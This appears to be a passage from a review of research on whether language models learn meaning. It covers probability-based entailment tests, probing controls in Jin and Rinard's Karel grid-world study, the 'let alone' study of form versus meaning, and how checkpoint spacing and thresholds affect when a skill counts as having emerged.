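The reversal might come from the models' probabilities or from the assumption that people avoid redundancy. The scores alone don't show which, so Merrill and colleagues looked at what people write. They took stretches of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, online reviews and a question-and-answer site, and selected those where two trained classifiers agreed that the first five sentences entailed the sixth. A person then removed the mistakes.

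| Source | Sentences entailed by the five before them |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.24% |
| Books3 | 0.27% |
| Reuters news | 0.38% |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 0.82% |
| Multi-News | 1.88% |

These percentages, though small, are far higher than the theory predicts. Suppose that every redundant sentence has an equally long alternative that conveys 10 nats of information (a nat is the unit of surprisal under natural logarithms). This assumption is modest, since even a 30-character sentence carries about 12 nats by a classic estimate of Claude Shannon's. A writer who follows the theory would then choose the redundant sentence at most once in about 22,000 cases, or 0.005% of the time. The rates in the table are roughly 50 to 400 times higher.

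By a manual count, about 44% of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier point. One reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon, then added "Not an orange- a lemon." About another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as "Fairly disappointed in the oysters" after a list of their faults. The published percentages are all consistent with a total of only 45 entailed sentences, two of them from Yahoo! Answers. That is enough to show that the predicted rate is much too low, but it gives only a rough estimate of the split between repetition and summary.

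Showing that the assumption about writers was wrong required human text, but not the training data of the models under test. Llama 2's corpus isn't public, so the check relied on people writing in much the same way elsewhere.

### Why the direction is reversed

People's redundancy doesn't by itself explain why the test works better in reverse. One reason to repeat something is that the reader may have missed it. Merrill and colleagues worked out that this effect should fade if the test states the first sentence several times, because a reader is unlikely to miss every repetition. With five repetitions, the test still worked better in reverse, and even improved. Replacing the repetitions with blank spaces also improved it, so the gain probably came from giving the model more tokens to compute with.

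Their preferred explanation is that an argument makes its conclusion easier to take in. They let the cost of y depend on the text before it, and write Δ(x, y) for the amount by which x lowers that cost. The measured score then becomes

$$\hat{E}(x,y) = E(x,y) + \Delta(x,y) - \Delta(y,y)$$

When x entails y, it often also explains y, so Δ(x, y) may be large enough to push the score above that of an unrelated sentence. If so, irrelevant material between the two sentences should lower the score. "Olivia lives in Paris" leads easily to "Olivia lives in France", but less easily if "James lives in Tokyo" comes in between. The largest models followed this pattern and the smaller ones did so inconsistently, which the study describes as weak evidence.

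The 2022 paper contains a simpler explanation. The writer who picks at random from the sentences they believe already produces the reversed direction. For such a writer, p(yy) equals p(y$), so the score is zero when x entails y and negative otherwise. Entailed sentences are then more common than others because everyone who believes x can sincerely write them. Perhaps people's preference for true sentences usually outweighs their dislike of redundancy, except where the redundancy is as obvious as in "James or Olivia".

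None of these explanations rules out a systematic error in the models' probabilities, as Merrill and colleagues acknowledge. Open training data could help check for one. At 20 tokens per sentence, Pythia's corpus has about 17 billion sentences. By the 2022 estimate, that is roughly enough to run the test on four-word sentences using counts from the corpus instead of model probabilities. If the counts also showed the reversed pattern, the cause would be in the text. If they matched the original theory, the models' probabilities would be wrong.

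### Sensitivity to entailment or a representation of it

The 2022 paper's general claim doesn't depend on its formula. The paper proves that a relation such as entailment can be recovered from the probabilities of texts whenever a difference in that relation changes the probability of at least one text. Human writing very likely meets this condition. But the proof doesn't supply a method for recovering the relation, and the method might be impossible to compute. The 2024 results are consistent with this, since the probabilities carry some information about entailment but no single rule extracts it.

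The varying direction also means that a high score can't be interpreted without knowing whether the sentences contain "or" or a passive, so the score doesn't measure entailment by itself. The model may still represent entailment. It might encode both that y follows from x and that people tend to restate some things and not others, in which case its probabilities would be as mixed as the ones in the study.

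Success also doesn't prove that the model has such a representation. "Mia was seen" may be likely after "Olivia saw Mia" because the model represents who was seen, or because texts tend to continue with the person mentioned last. Testing sentences like "Mia, Olivia saw" would help separate these explanations, because Mia is the person seen but Olivia is mentioned last.

Even a perfect score would not count against Bender and Koller's main point, because entailments, like the equations between logical formulas, still hold when the things the words stand for are consistently swapped. Merrill and colleagues say that ideal models encode meaning in an "inferentialist sense", which is close to Piantadosi and Hill's view that meaning lies in relations between concepts. To test whether real models also encode meaning in that sense, a researcher would have to find an internal state that tracks whether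 one sentence follows from another, then change it and see whether the probability of the second sentence changes.

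## Whether a probe finds meaning in the model or learns it itself

Suppose a model reads "Ann sold Bob the car", and a probe predicts from the model's internal states that Bob now owns the car. The internal states may represent who owns the car. Or they may record only the words in order, and the probe may have learned from thousands of labelled examples that the name after "sold" is the new owner's. The probe would get the same score either way. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, call the second explanation the syntactic record hypothesis. They built a small artificial corpus to test it because the usual checks on probes can't rule it out.

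### Random labels, simple probes and untrained models

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to sort words into 45 parts of speech. They also trained the same kinds of probes on a control task, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

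| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 numbers | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 numbers | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A linear probe can only weight and add the model's internal numbers, while a probe with a hidden layer can combine them in more complicated ways. In this case, the hidden layer raised the probe's score by 0.1 points on parts of speech and by more than 20 points on random labels.

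This is a good reason to prefer simple probes, but they can miss things. When Hewitt and Liang had probes find the word that each word depends on grammatically, the simplest got 89.0% and one with two hidden layers got 93.9%. Wu and colleagues' simple probe found nothing in a masked model that could evaluate logical formulas. As *Excess Separability* (2026) summarizes the dilemma from earlier work, a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, while a linear probe's failure shows only that the property isn't available in linear form at that point in the model.

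Another check is to run the probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6% on the second layer of ELMo and 96.3% on a version whose layers for combining words were untrained. Without the comparison, the 96.6% would look like evidence that training had taught the second layer about grammar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses 100 randomly initialised copies of a model as the baseline and counts only the trained model's gain over them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar problem with automatic descriptions of a model's internal features. It scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features' concepts occur in text, and the scores were similar for trained and randomised Pythia models.

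Subtracting a probe's accuracy on random labels doesn't cleanly remove the probe's contribution, because that accuracy also depends on the model's internal states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probe ran on a random model.

Even if a probe does clearly better on a trained model than on random networks, the model may not have computed anything interesting. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, count a decoded property as learned only if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. For example, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography. Piantadosi and Hill cite a theorem about reconstructing a whole system from one measurement as a reason to think that text carries hidden structure. Li and colleagues treat the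 same theorem as a reason for caution, because a network may contain that structure only because its input did.

None of these checks rules out the possibility that the internal states record only syntax. Suppose the states list a program's operations and the probe learns to execute them. The probe would do well on the real task and badly on random labels, which follow no rule, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the internal states genuinely encode the property. The probe would probably also do worse on an untrained model, because training had produced a clearer record of the words.

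### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard used Karel, a programming language for teaching beginners, in which a robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid containing obstacles and markers. They kept five operations: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. Their programs have no loops or conditions, so each program is a list of operations, and each operation produces one new state of the grid.

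They generated 500,000 random programs with 6 to 10 operations each. For every program, they drew five random grids, ran the program on them and recorded the results. Each training item contains these five input-output pairs, with one token per grid square, followed by the program. They then trained a 350-million-weight model from scratch to predict the next token, for about 2.5 billion tokens, or six passes through the corpus.

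Jin and Rinard define a program's meaning through its traces. A trace is the sequence of states the program passes through when it runs on a given input. The training text includes the grids before and after each run but never the states in between, which the probe has to find.

The probe predicts a simplified version called the abstract state, which has three features: the robot's position relative to its starting square, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle is directly ahead. Semantic content is the geometric mean of the probe's accuracies on the three:

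$$\text{semantic content} = \sqrt[3]{a_{\text{position}} \cdot a_{\text{direction}} \cdot a_{\text{obstacle}}}$$

Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% would give a semantic content of about 80%.

To test the model itself, Jin and Rinard gave it 10,000 new sets of input-output pairs and had it write a program for each. A program counts as correct if it turns all five inputs into the right outputs. Training went through three phases:

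| Part of training | What the model wrote | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | highly repetitive programs | about 10% |
| 50% to 75% | much more varied programs | from 10% to 25% |
| 75% to the end | programs about as varied as before | from 25% to 92.4% |

They call the first phase babbling and identify the second mainly with learning syntax and the third mainly with learning semantics. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every question with nine `pickMarker` operations. That answer could still be right about 10% of the time, because the test programs have 1 to 10 operations, many of the short ones leave the robot where it started, and markers under the robot don't count. The labels for the later phases fit less well, since the model's predictions of the program text kept improving until the end of training.

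### What the probe found

About every 5% of training, Jin and Rinard saved the model's internal states while it wrote programs. They averaged the states over the layers, which gave 1,024 numbers per operation, and trained a probe to predict the abstract state that the next operation would produce. At the end of training, semantic content was 63.2% with a linear probe, 79.1% with a probe that had one hidden layer and 82.3% with a probe that had two.

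In the second half of training, semantic content rose along with the share of correct programs. A straight line fitted to these two measures across checkpoints accounts for 90.4%, 88.6% and 82.1% of the variation for the three probes. These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the published significance levels imply only nine checkpoints, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same period will be strongly correlated.

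The probes could also predict states further ahead, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign that the model encodes what it is going to write. This evidence is weak, because someone who knew the current state and assumed it wouldn't change would do about as well. They would be right 83.9% of the time one operation later and 75.6% two operations later, compared with 79.2% and 77.3% for the best probe.

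### Giving the operations new meanings

To test the syntactic record hypothesis, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations do without changing the programs or the model. They used two alternative sets of rules:

| Operation | "Flip" rules | "Adversarial" rules |
|---|---|---|
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | turn left |
| `pickMarker` | unchanged | turn right |
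| `putMarker` | unchanged | turn left |

The control then works as follows:

1. Take a program that the model has written and the internal states it had while writing it.
2. Run the program again from the same starting grid under the alternative rules, which gives a new trace.
3. Train a new probe to predict the new abstract states from the old internal states.
4. Compare its accuracy with the original probe's.

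If the internal states contain only the starting grid and a list of operations, the new probe has all the information it needs. Interpreting `turnRight` as "move" is no harder in principle than interpreting it as "turn right", so the two probes should do about equally well.

If the internal states contain the robot's position under the ordinary rules, the new probe has a harder task. Suppose the robot starts facing north. Under the ordinary rules, the program `turnRight`, `move` leaves it one square to the east, facing east, and so do three `turnLeft` operations and a `move`. Under the adversarial rules, the short program leaves the robot one square to the north, facing west, while the long one leaves it on its starting square, facing south. A probe given only "one square east, facing east" couldn't determine which of these results was right.

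In another version, Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids in the prompt with empty ones and had the model process the original program instead of writing its own. The table gives the semantic content for both versions.

| Probe | Output grids | Ordinary rules | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | shown | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | shown | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
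| Two hidden layers | shown | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |
| Linear | hidden | 54.6% | 54.2% | 47.6% |
| One hidden layer | hidden | 62.3% | 62.3% | 50.2% |
| Two hidden layers | hidden | 63.8% | 63.7% | 51.3% |

When the output grids were shown, every probe did worse under the alternative rules, so Jin and Rinard reject the hypothesis that the internal states record only syntax. In the babbling phase, the probes did almost equally well under the ordinary and flip rules, as expected if the model had not yet learned any meaning.

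The differences are fairly small, though. The best probe still got 76.1% under rules the model had never encountered, so the model's internal states must contain a lot of information about the operations themselves. They apparently contain both a record of the program and something closer to the robot's position, and much of the original 82.3% may come from the record.

### A fairer comparison

Jin and Rinard, who invented this control, make the strongest criticism of it in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024). First, the output grids in the prompt show where the robot ends up under the ordinary rules, which could help the original probe but not the new one. Second, the adversarial rules treat the two marker operations, which don't normally affect the abstract state, as turns. This gives the new probe more to keep track of, which alone might make it do worse.

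The flip difference almost disappeared in the hidden-output results, which already suggested that the first fault mattered. The adversarial difference remained, but it still had the second fault.

For the new experiment, Jin and Rinard used randomly chosen programs, replaced the final grid in the prompt with the starting grid, and swapped the meanings of only the three operations that affect the abstract state. Under the new rules, `turnRight` turns left, `turnLeft` moves and `move` turns right. The two sets of rules should be equally hard to learn, because they differ only in which name goes with which action.

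This symmetry also saves the cost of training a second language model. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from rules A and the probe has to predict states under rules B. Call the ordinary rules M and the exchanged ones M′. The language model's contribution is the accuracy lost if it had learned from M′ instead, or acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M). If predicting M′ from a model trained on M is at least as easy as the reverse, so that acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M), then

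$$\text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M', M) \;\geq\; \text{acc}(M, M) - \text{acc}(M, M')$$

The right-hand side needs only a second probe. If it is positive, so is the language model's contribution.

The probes covered programs with 1 to 15 operations. For states that could have appeared as final grids in the training text, the probe with two hidden layers was about 51% accurate, 15 points higher than under the exchanged rules. For states after too few or too many operations to have appeared there, it was about 58% accurate, but only 7 points higher than under the exchanged rules. The second group therefore gave less evidence of meaning in the model, despite the higher accuracy. Accuracy was also higher than under the exchanged rules when Jin and Rinard trained the probe on one group of states and tested it on the other.

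Exchanging only `move` and `turnLeft` gave nearly the same results, but exchanging only `turnLeft` and `turnRight` gave a difference of about zero. The second result doesn't count against the main finding, because the robot's new path is usually a mirror image of the old one, and a probe can easily learn to reverse it. However, how much meaning the method appears to find depends largely on the choice of alternative rules.

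The corrected experiment doesn't rule out a case between a bare record and a full trace, in which the model has learned that `turnLeft` and `turnRight` cancel out and represents them as opposites. A probe could then more easily add up the turns under the ordinary rules, even if the model never computed where the robot was. That would be some knowledge of what the operations mean, but less than Jin and Rinard claim.

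The method is hard to use on English. To apply it to parts of speech, a researcher would need to know what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb, and *Latent Causal Probing* questions whether that makes sense. A researcher could relabel sales so that the seller ends up with the car, but this would have the same weakness as swapping left and right, because with only two people involved the new answer is always the opposite of the old one.

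A more practical lesson is to design the control around a specific shortcut the probe could take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore also measures how well the probes separate successes from failures among states at the same position. All 50 probes did this better than their controls.

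### Programs shorter than any in the training text

The model might also have memorized the intermediate states during training. If the training data included an example of the program `turnRight`, `move` with the resulting grid, the model could retrieve that grid when a longer program began with the same two operations.

Jin and Rinard ruled out this simple form of recall when they generated the corpus. Every training program has at least six operations, so the training text contains no final grid from a program with five or fewer. If the probe can find states after one to five operations, the model must have computed them some other way. The table gives the accuracy of the probe with two hidden layers.

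| Operations so far | Appeared as a final grid in training | Position | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 93.3% | 89.1% |
| 3 | no | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| 5 | no | 74.9% | 87.1% |
| 6 | yes | 73.6% | 87.6% |
| 8 | yes | 62.9% | 75.0% |

Accuracy on position falls steadily, as one would expect if the model works through the program and its errors accumulate. If the model were only recalling final grids, accuracy should jump at six operations. The linear probe's accuracy on direction did jump there, from 51.5% to 59.9%, and Jin and Rinard accept that the model also does some recall.

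The high scores for very short programs partly reflect how easy those programs are, so the scores for longer unseen programs are better evidence. Only one operation in five moves the robot, so a probe that always predicted "still on the starting square" would be right at least 80% of the time after one operation.

The corpus also contains longer programs that have the same effect on the robot as short ones. For example, `turnRight`, `move` and four `pickMarker` operations affect the robot in the same way as `turnRight`, `move` alone. A model could use such an example to find the state after two operations, but only if it had learned that `pickMarker` doesn't affect the robot's position, which is already part of what the operation means.

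This test depends on knowing the entire corpus, because the probe's accuracies don't show which states the model had seen. With a large open corpus of real code, a researcher could search for the same program and output, but it would be much harder to find every program that does the same thing with different code.

### What the input-output examples contribute

The five pairs of grids before each program work much like unit tests, which Bender and Koller count as more than form. They can accept these results and still maintain that form alone isn't enough. Without the grids, there would be nothing to learn, because the programs are random lists of operations and nothing in them would distinguish `move` from `turnLeft`.

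The model received the grids and programs as ordinary tokens and learned to connect them through next-token prediction. Bender and Koller thought a developer would have to equip a model to interpret such examples, so this part of their argument looks wrong. The model needed examples during training, but afterwards it could follow a program largely without them. When the output grids were hidden, the probes could still find the state after the operations the model had already processed. The best probe's semantic content was 82.5%, compared with 85.6% when the grids were visible.

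The text still doesn't determine which direction is left and which is right. If a reader mirrored every grid from left to right and took `turnRight` to mean "turn left", every example would remain correct. Similarly, the logical formulas didn't determine which value was true and which was false.

The domain is also tiny. Real programs have variables, loops and functions, and real corpora don't put five correct examples before every program. Jin and Rinard's result refutes the claim that next-token prediction can never teach a model what programs do. But it doesn't show how many worked examples a model needs, or how much of the meaning of ordinary code it would learn from a corpus where such examples are scarce.

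### Whether the model uses the states

A model might represent the robot's position without ever using it. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal states have two parts, one containing a representation of the world and the other containing everything that affects the output. A probe would find the representation, but changing it would not change the output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews evidence that probes can pick up properties irrelevant to the task the network learned.

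The correlation between probe accuracy and correct programs makes it less likely that the probe learned the meaning itself in the grid-world study, but doesn't rule it out. Both could improve because the model was getting better at reading the grids. The alternative rules don't settle this either, since they change what the probe has to predict, not the model's behaviour. A more direct test would be to alter the internal states so that the probe predicts a different position, and then check whether the model writes a program that starts from there.

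Researchers have made such changes in other models. Li and colleagues describe a network trained on product reviews in which one internal number tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote positive or negative text depending on the value at which that number was fixed. In a network trained on records of Othello games, researchers changed the internal values from which a probe read the board position, and the network's next moves fitted the altered board. Later studies found that the Othello network also relied on various brittle rules of thumb, so the board it represented explained only part of how it played.

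## Whether models learn grammatical form before meaning

Someone who says "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that a huge rock is harder to lift than a tiny one. A language model could learn where "let alone" fits in a sentence without learning this implication. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, tested models on both, using "let alone" and the similar phrases "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". They found that models learn the form of these phrases well before the meaning. Their tests use only the probabilities that a model gives to sentences, so the results can't be due to a trained probe learning the form or meaning itself.

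### The rock test

Each phrase joins two things and places the second further along a scale than the first. For every phrase, Scivetti and colleagues made about 3,500 pairs of sentences from 198 templates. The first sentence of each pair contains the phrase, and the second comes in two versions that differ by one word: "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" and "Lifting a tiny rock is harder than lifting a huge one".

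A model that knows anything about rocks will prefer "easier" whether or not it understands "let alone". The test therefore also runs each item with "or" in place of the phrase. In both cases, it measures how much more surprising the implausible version is:

$$D = \text{surprisal(implausible version)} - \text{surprisal(plausible version)}$$

The model gets the item right if D is larger with "let alone" than with "or". The surprisals below are invented.

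| Model | First sentence | "easier" | "harder" | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | with "let alone" | 20.0 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| A | with "or" | 20.5 | 22.5 | 2.0 |
| B | with "let alone" | 18.0 | 23.0 | 5.0 |
| B | with "or" | 18.0 | 23.2 | 5.2 |

Model A is scored as correct because "let alone" strengthens its preference for "easier". Model B has a stronger preference for "easier" but is scored as wrong, because "let alone" slightly weakens that preference. Random guessing would score 50%. The score doesn't depend on the size of the shift, so 95% means that the phrase nearly always shifts the model's preference in the right direction, possibly by very little.

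Scivetti and colleagues also swapped the adjectives. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, oddly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift. A model that understands the phrase should now give "harder" a higher probability than it does when "or" replaces "let alone", even if "easier" is still more likely.

The tests of form use three changes that are acceptable with an ordinary conjunction but not with "let alone":

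- repeating the clause ("I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone I couldn't lift a huge one")
- removing the negation ("I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one")
- moving the phrase to the front ("A tiny rock, let alone a huge one, I couldn't lift")

A model passes if the change raises the sentence's surprisal more with the phrase than with the conjunction.

### Small models learn only the form

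Scivetti and colleagues tested 36 finished models, and even very small ones did well on grammatical form. The smallest GPT-2 scored 99.3%. A model with 68 million weights from Ettin, an open suite that pairs masked models with autoregressive ones, scored 96.3%.

Most models with fewer than about 400 million weights scored at or below chance on meaning. The clearest exception was a masked Ettin model with 150 million weights, which scored 78.0%, and the smallest GPT-2 scored 61.7%. Some scores were too far below chance to come from guessing. The smallest masked Ettin model scored 32.0%, so the phrases must have shifted its predictions in the wrong direction fairly consistently.

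Larger models generally did better, but not steadily, as the Pythia scores show.

| Pythia model, in weights | Score on meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 million | 51.1% |
| 160 million | 36.2% |
| 410 million | 52.0% |
| 1 billion | 71.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 56.9% |
| 2.8 billion | 86.7% |
| 6.9 billion | 82.3% |
| 12 billion | 96.5% |

The next best were Ettin's masked model with 400 million weights (93.3%) and its autoregressive model with 1 billion (92.2%). When Scivetti and colleagues considered size, amount of training text and type of model together, only size had a statistically significant effect.

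They also report that every model trained on roughly as much text as a person encounters while growing up failed the tests of meaning. This claim is harder to check because their full table of results for the 36 models includes no such model.

### How often the phrases occur

Because the training data of Pythia and OLMo 3 are public, Scivetti and colleagues could count the four phrases in them. Some matches use the phrase in a different sense, as in "it costs much less", so they read 100 matches per phrase from COCA, a large corpus of American English, and counted how many had the relevant sense. The fifth column below shows that share multiplied by the count for Pythia.

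| Phrase | Matches per billion tokens, OLMo 3 | Matches per billion tokens, Pythia | Real examples in COCA sample | Estimated real examples per billion tokens, Pythia | Pythia-12b's score on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| let alone | 4,261 | 2,874 | 100% | 2,900 | 98.9% |
| much less | 8,671 | 5,521 | 44% | 2,400 | 98.1% |
| not to mention | 3,862 | 2,183 | 38% | 830 | 92.7% |
| never mind | 807 | 796 | 31% | 250 | 96.3% |

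The phrases are rare, but a full Pythia run of 300 billion tokens would include about 860,000 examples of "let alone" and 74,000 of "never mind". By step 1,000, after less than 1% of the run, the model would have read "let alone" about 6,000 times. A lack of examples alone is therefore unlikely to explain why small models fail on the phrase's meaning.

"Let alone" is the most common of the four in the relevant sense and the least ambiguous, and Pythia-12b learned its meaning earliest. Scivetti and colleagues suggest a connection but don't claim to have shown one. The final scores don't follow frequency closely. "Never mind" scored higher than "not to mention" with less than a third as many examples. More examples don't guarantee a better model, either. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model had about 25 million occurrences of "let alone" in its training text, nearly 30 times as many as Pythia,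 but scored 79.9% on it, compared with 89.0% for the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model.

### The order in which Pythia-12b learned them

To find out when models learn form and meaning, Scivetti and colleagues tested 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12b, spaced more closely at the start of training. They also tested the two best Ettin models at their first 50 checkpoints, which cover about 400 billion tokens.

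Pythia-12b's score on form peaked much earlier than its score on meaning. Its scores on two general benchmarks, one of grammar and one of the properties of everyday things, also levelled off before its meaning score rose above chance. The meaning score followed a similar path whether the implied statement was plausible or not, though it ended up higher on plausible items. The two Ettin models' scores were less stable. Early in training, they jumped on plausible items but not on implausible ones, so the models were probably relying on world knowledge for a time.

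Scivetti and colleagues then looked for other skills that improved at the same time as meaning. They compared gains from one checkpoint to the next, because scores that all rise during training would correlate anyway. Gains in meaning had almost no correlation with gains in form, but had a correlation of 0.48 with gains on the physical relations part of EWoK, a benchmark of basic world knowledge.

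That figure is rather uncertain because 19 checkpoints provide only 18 gains, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.8. Physical relations also had the highest correlation among several areas of knowledge, and the highest of several correlations tends to be partly luck. Scivetti and colleagues stress that the evidence is not causal, since they don't know what would happen if the relevant knowledge were missing from the training text.

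### Whether the two tests are equally hard

Scivetti and colleagues acknowledge that the tests of form and meaning also differ in kind. The form tests only require a model to detect that something is wrong within one sentence, while the meaning test requires it to infer what the sentence implies, combine this with knowledge of the sizes of rocks, and apply the result to a word in the next sentence. Models may appear to learn form first only because the form tests are easier.

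Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, found that models learned verb meaning before grammar. They trained small models with GPT-2's design on four kinds of text, including speech to children and Wikipedia, using 10 million tokens of each, and averaged the results over five runs. To test verb meaning, they checked whether a model preferred "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" to the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit". To test grammar, they used agreement between subject and verb, as in "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys". After one pass through the speech to children, models scored almost 80% on verb meaning and less than 60% on agreement. Early in training, scores were higher on verb meaning than on agreement for all four kinds of text.

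However, Padovani and colleagues' test of meaning is fairly easy to pass without much grammar. When they shuffled the words in every training sentence, the score for speech to children fell only from 92.9% to about 80%. A model can apparently get most of its score by learning which words occur together, such as "sit" and "stool". The models also did well only on sentences from the kind of text they had trained on. Padovani and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned how verbs behave in that kind of text, but the models may instead have learned which words occur together there.

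Other measures give mixed results. EleutherAI trained probes on checkpoints from its repeated Pythia runs. The probes mostly got better at detecting grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, and more semantic ones, such as sentiment, over the same period, from about step 1,000 to step 10,000. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) found that the part of Pythia-6.9b's internal states associated with syntax peaked much earlier than the part associated with meaning. In Jin and Rinard's grid world, too, the model's programs became varied before most were correct.

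These results don't contradict one another, because each study tests a different aspect of form and meaning. There is good evidence that models learn the form of "let alone" before its meaning, but no comparable evidence that they learn form before meaning in general. Finding out would require equally hard tests of form and meaning, and it isn't clear how to choose them.

### The order of 91 small skills

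Liu and colleagues classify tasks as simple or composite, so they don't have to divide skills into form and meaning. They expected models to learn simple tasks before the composite tasks that combine them, and different models to learn tasks in a similar order. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 are composite. For example, one simple task is to turn "run" into "running", another is to write a word in capitals, and the composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

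Copying came first in all the models, along with easy questions about whom a pronoun refers to. Changing letters to capitals came next, then plurals and other word forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Harder reasoning and many composite tasks came last. This order roughly fits "form before meaning", but it fits "easy before hard" at least as well. The pronoun questions don't fit "form before meaning" because they came early, yet one requires the model to work out that "she" in "Alice told Bob that she would be late" refers to Alice, which depends on more than form.

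In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before only one part, and in 3 it emerged before both. If the order were random and there were no ties, each outcome would occur about 25 times.

All three complete reversals involved naming a first letter. The example for the simple task uses a whole sentence ("the cat went up the tree"), while the composite tasks use single words, so the composite tasks may have had easier inputs.

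Arithmetic alone can also make composite skills appear later. If a model gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, and errors in the two steps are independent, it will get both right only 72% of the time. If a skill counts as learned at 80% accuracy, the model has learned both steps but not the composite, even if it combines them perfectly. The delay is therefore weak evidence that models learn to combine skills at a separate, later stage.

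The average rank correlation of 0.81 between models' orders of emergence depends on the definition of emergence. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compare four definitions on 36 pairs of models.

| A model has learned a task when its accuracy first reaches | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.955 |
| 80%, and stays there for three checkpoints in a row | 0.790 | 0.599 | 0.961 |
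| half of its own best score on the task | 0.528 | 0.085 | 0.866 |
| 80% of its own best score on the task | 0.500 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the fixed thresholds. A weak model whose best score is 10% reaches half of that at 5%, and it would be odd to say that it has learned the task by then. This objection is fair, but fixed thresholds give a late date to any task on which models improve slowly or never score highly. The order can therefore match between two models partly because the same tasks are hard for both. Thresholds relative to a model's best score remove much of this effect, and the timing then matches only moderately. The results are good evidence that models share an order of difficulty, but weaker evidence that they learn tasks on the same timetable.

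### Putting a date on a learning curve

The choice of threshold also affects the date for a single model. The figures below are an invented learning curve for one skill over 200 billion tokens.

| Tokens, in billions | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8% | 22% | 43% | 54% | 63% | 70% | 75% | 79% | 81% | 82% |

The next table gives the emergence point for each threshold, in billions of tokens, depending on which checkpoints are available.

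| Threshold | Every 20 billion tokens | At 20, 40, 80, 160 and 200 billion | At 100 and 200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the best score (41%) | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| 50% | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| 80% of the best score (65.6%) | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| 80% | 180 | 200 | 200 |

The same learning curve can put the point at which the model learned the skill anywhere from 60 billion to 200 billion tokens, depending on the spacing between checkpoints and the score that counts as having learned it. Wider spacing can only make the date later. Raising the required score also makes it later, especially where the curve is nearly flat. At 160 billion tokens, for example, the model scores 79%, and gaining one more percentage point takes up to another 20 billion tokens.

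Studies often leave wide gaps between checkpoints. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues used Pythia checkpoints at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, and then every 10,000 steps (about 21 billion tokens). In their list for OLMo 3, the gap between steps 512,000 and 1,024,000 covers about 2.1 trillion tokens, seven times Pythia's entire training run. The gap hardly matters for a representation that has already settled, but if a skill appeared just after step 512,000, the study would detect it up to 2.1 trillion tokens too late.

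The order in which a model learns two skills sometimes depends less on the chosen threshold than the dates do. If one skill's learning curve stays above the other's throughout training, that skill reaches any fixed threshold first, or at the same checkpoint. If the curves cross, the order depends on the threshold. Suppose a second invented skill reaches 60% after 40 billion tokens but never gets above 75%. The model counts as learning this skill before the first one if the threshold is 50%, but as never learning it if the threshold is 80%.

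Pythia-12b learned general grammar before it learned the meaning of "let alone". This order doesn't depend on the exact threshold used, because its performance on grammar had levelled off before its performance on meaning rose above chance. The number of tokens between the two is much less certain.

### The dispute over sudden emergence

If a skill appeared all at once, the choice of threshold would hardly matter. Researchers have argued about sudden emergence mostly by comparing models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one model. *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities are absent in small models and appear abruptly above a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from how researchers score the answers.

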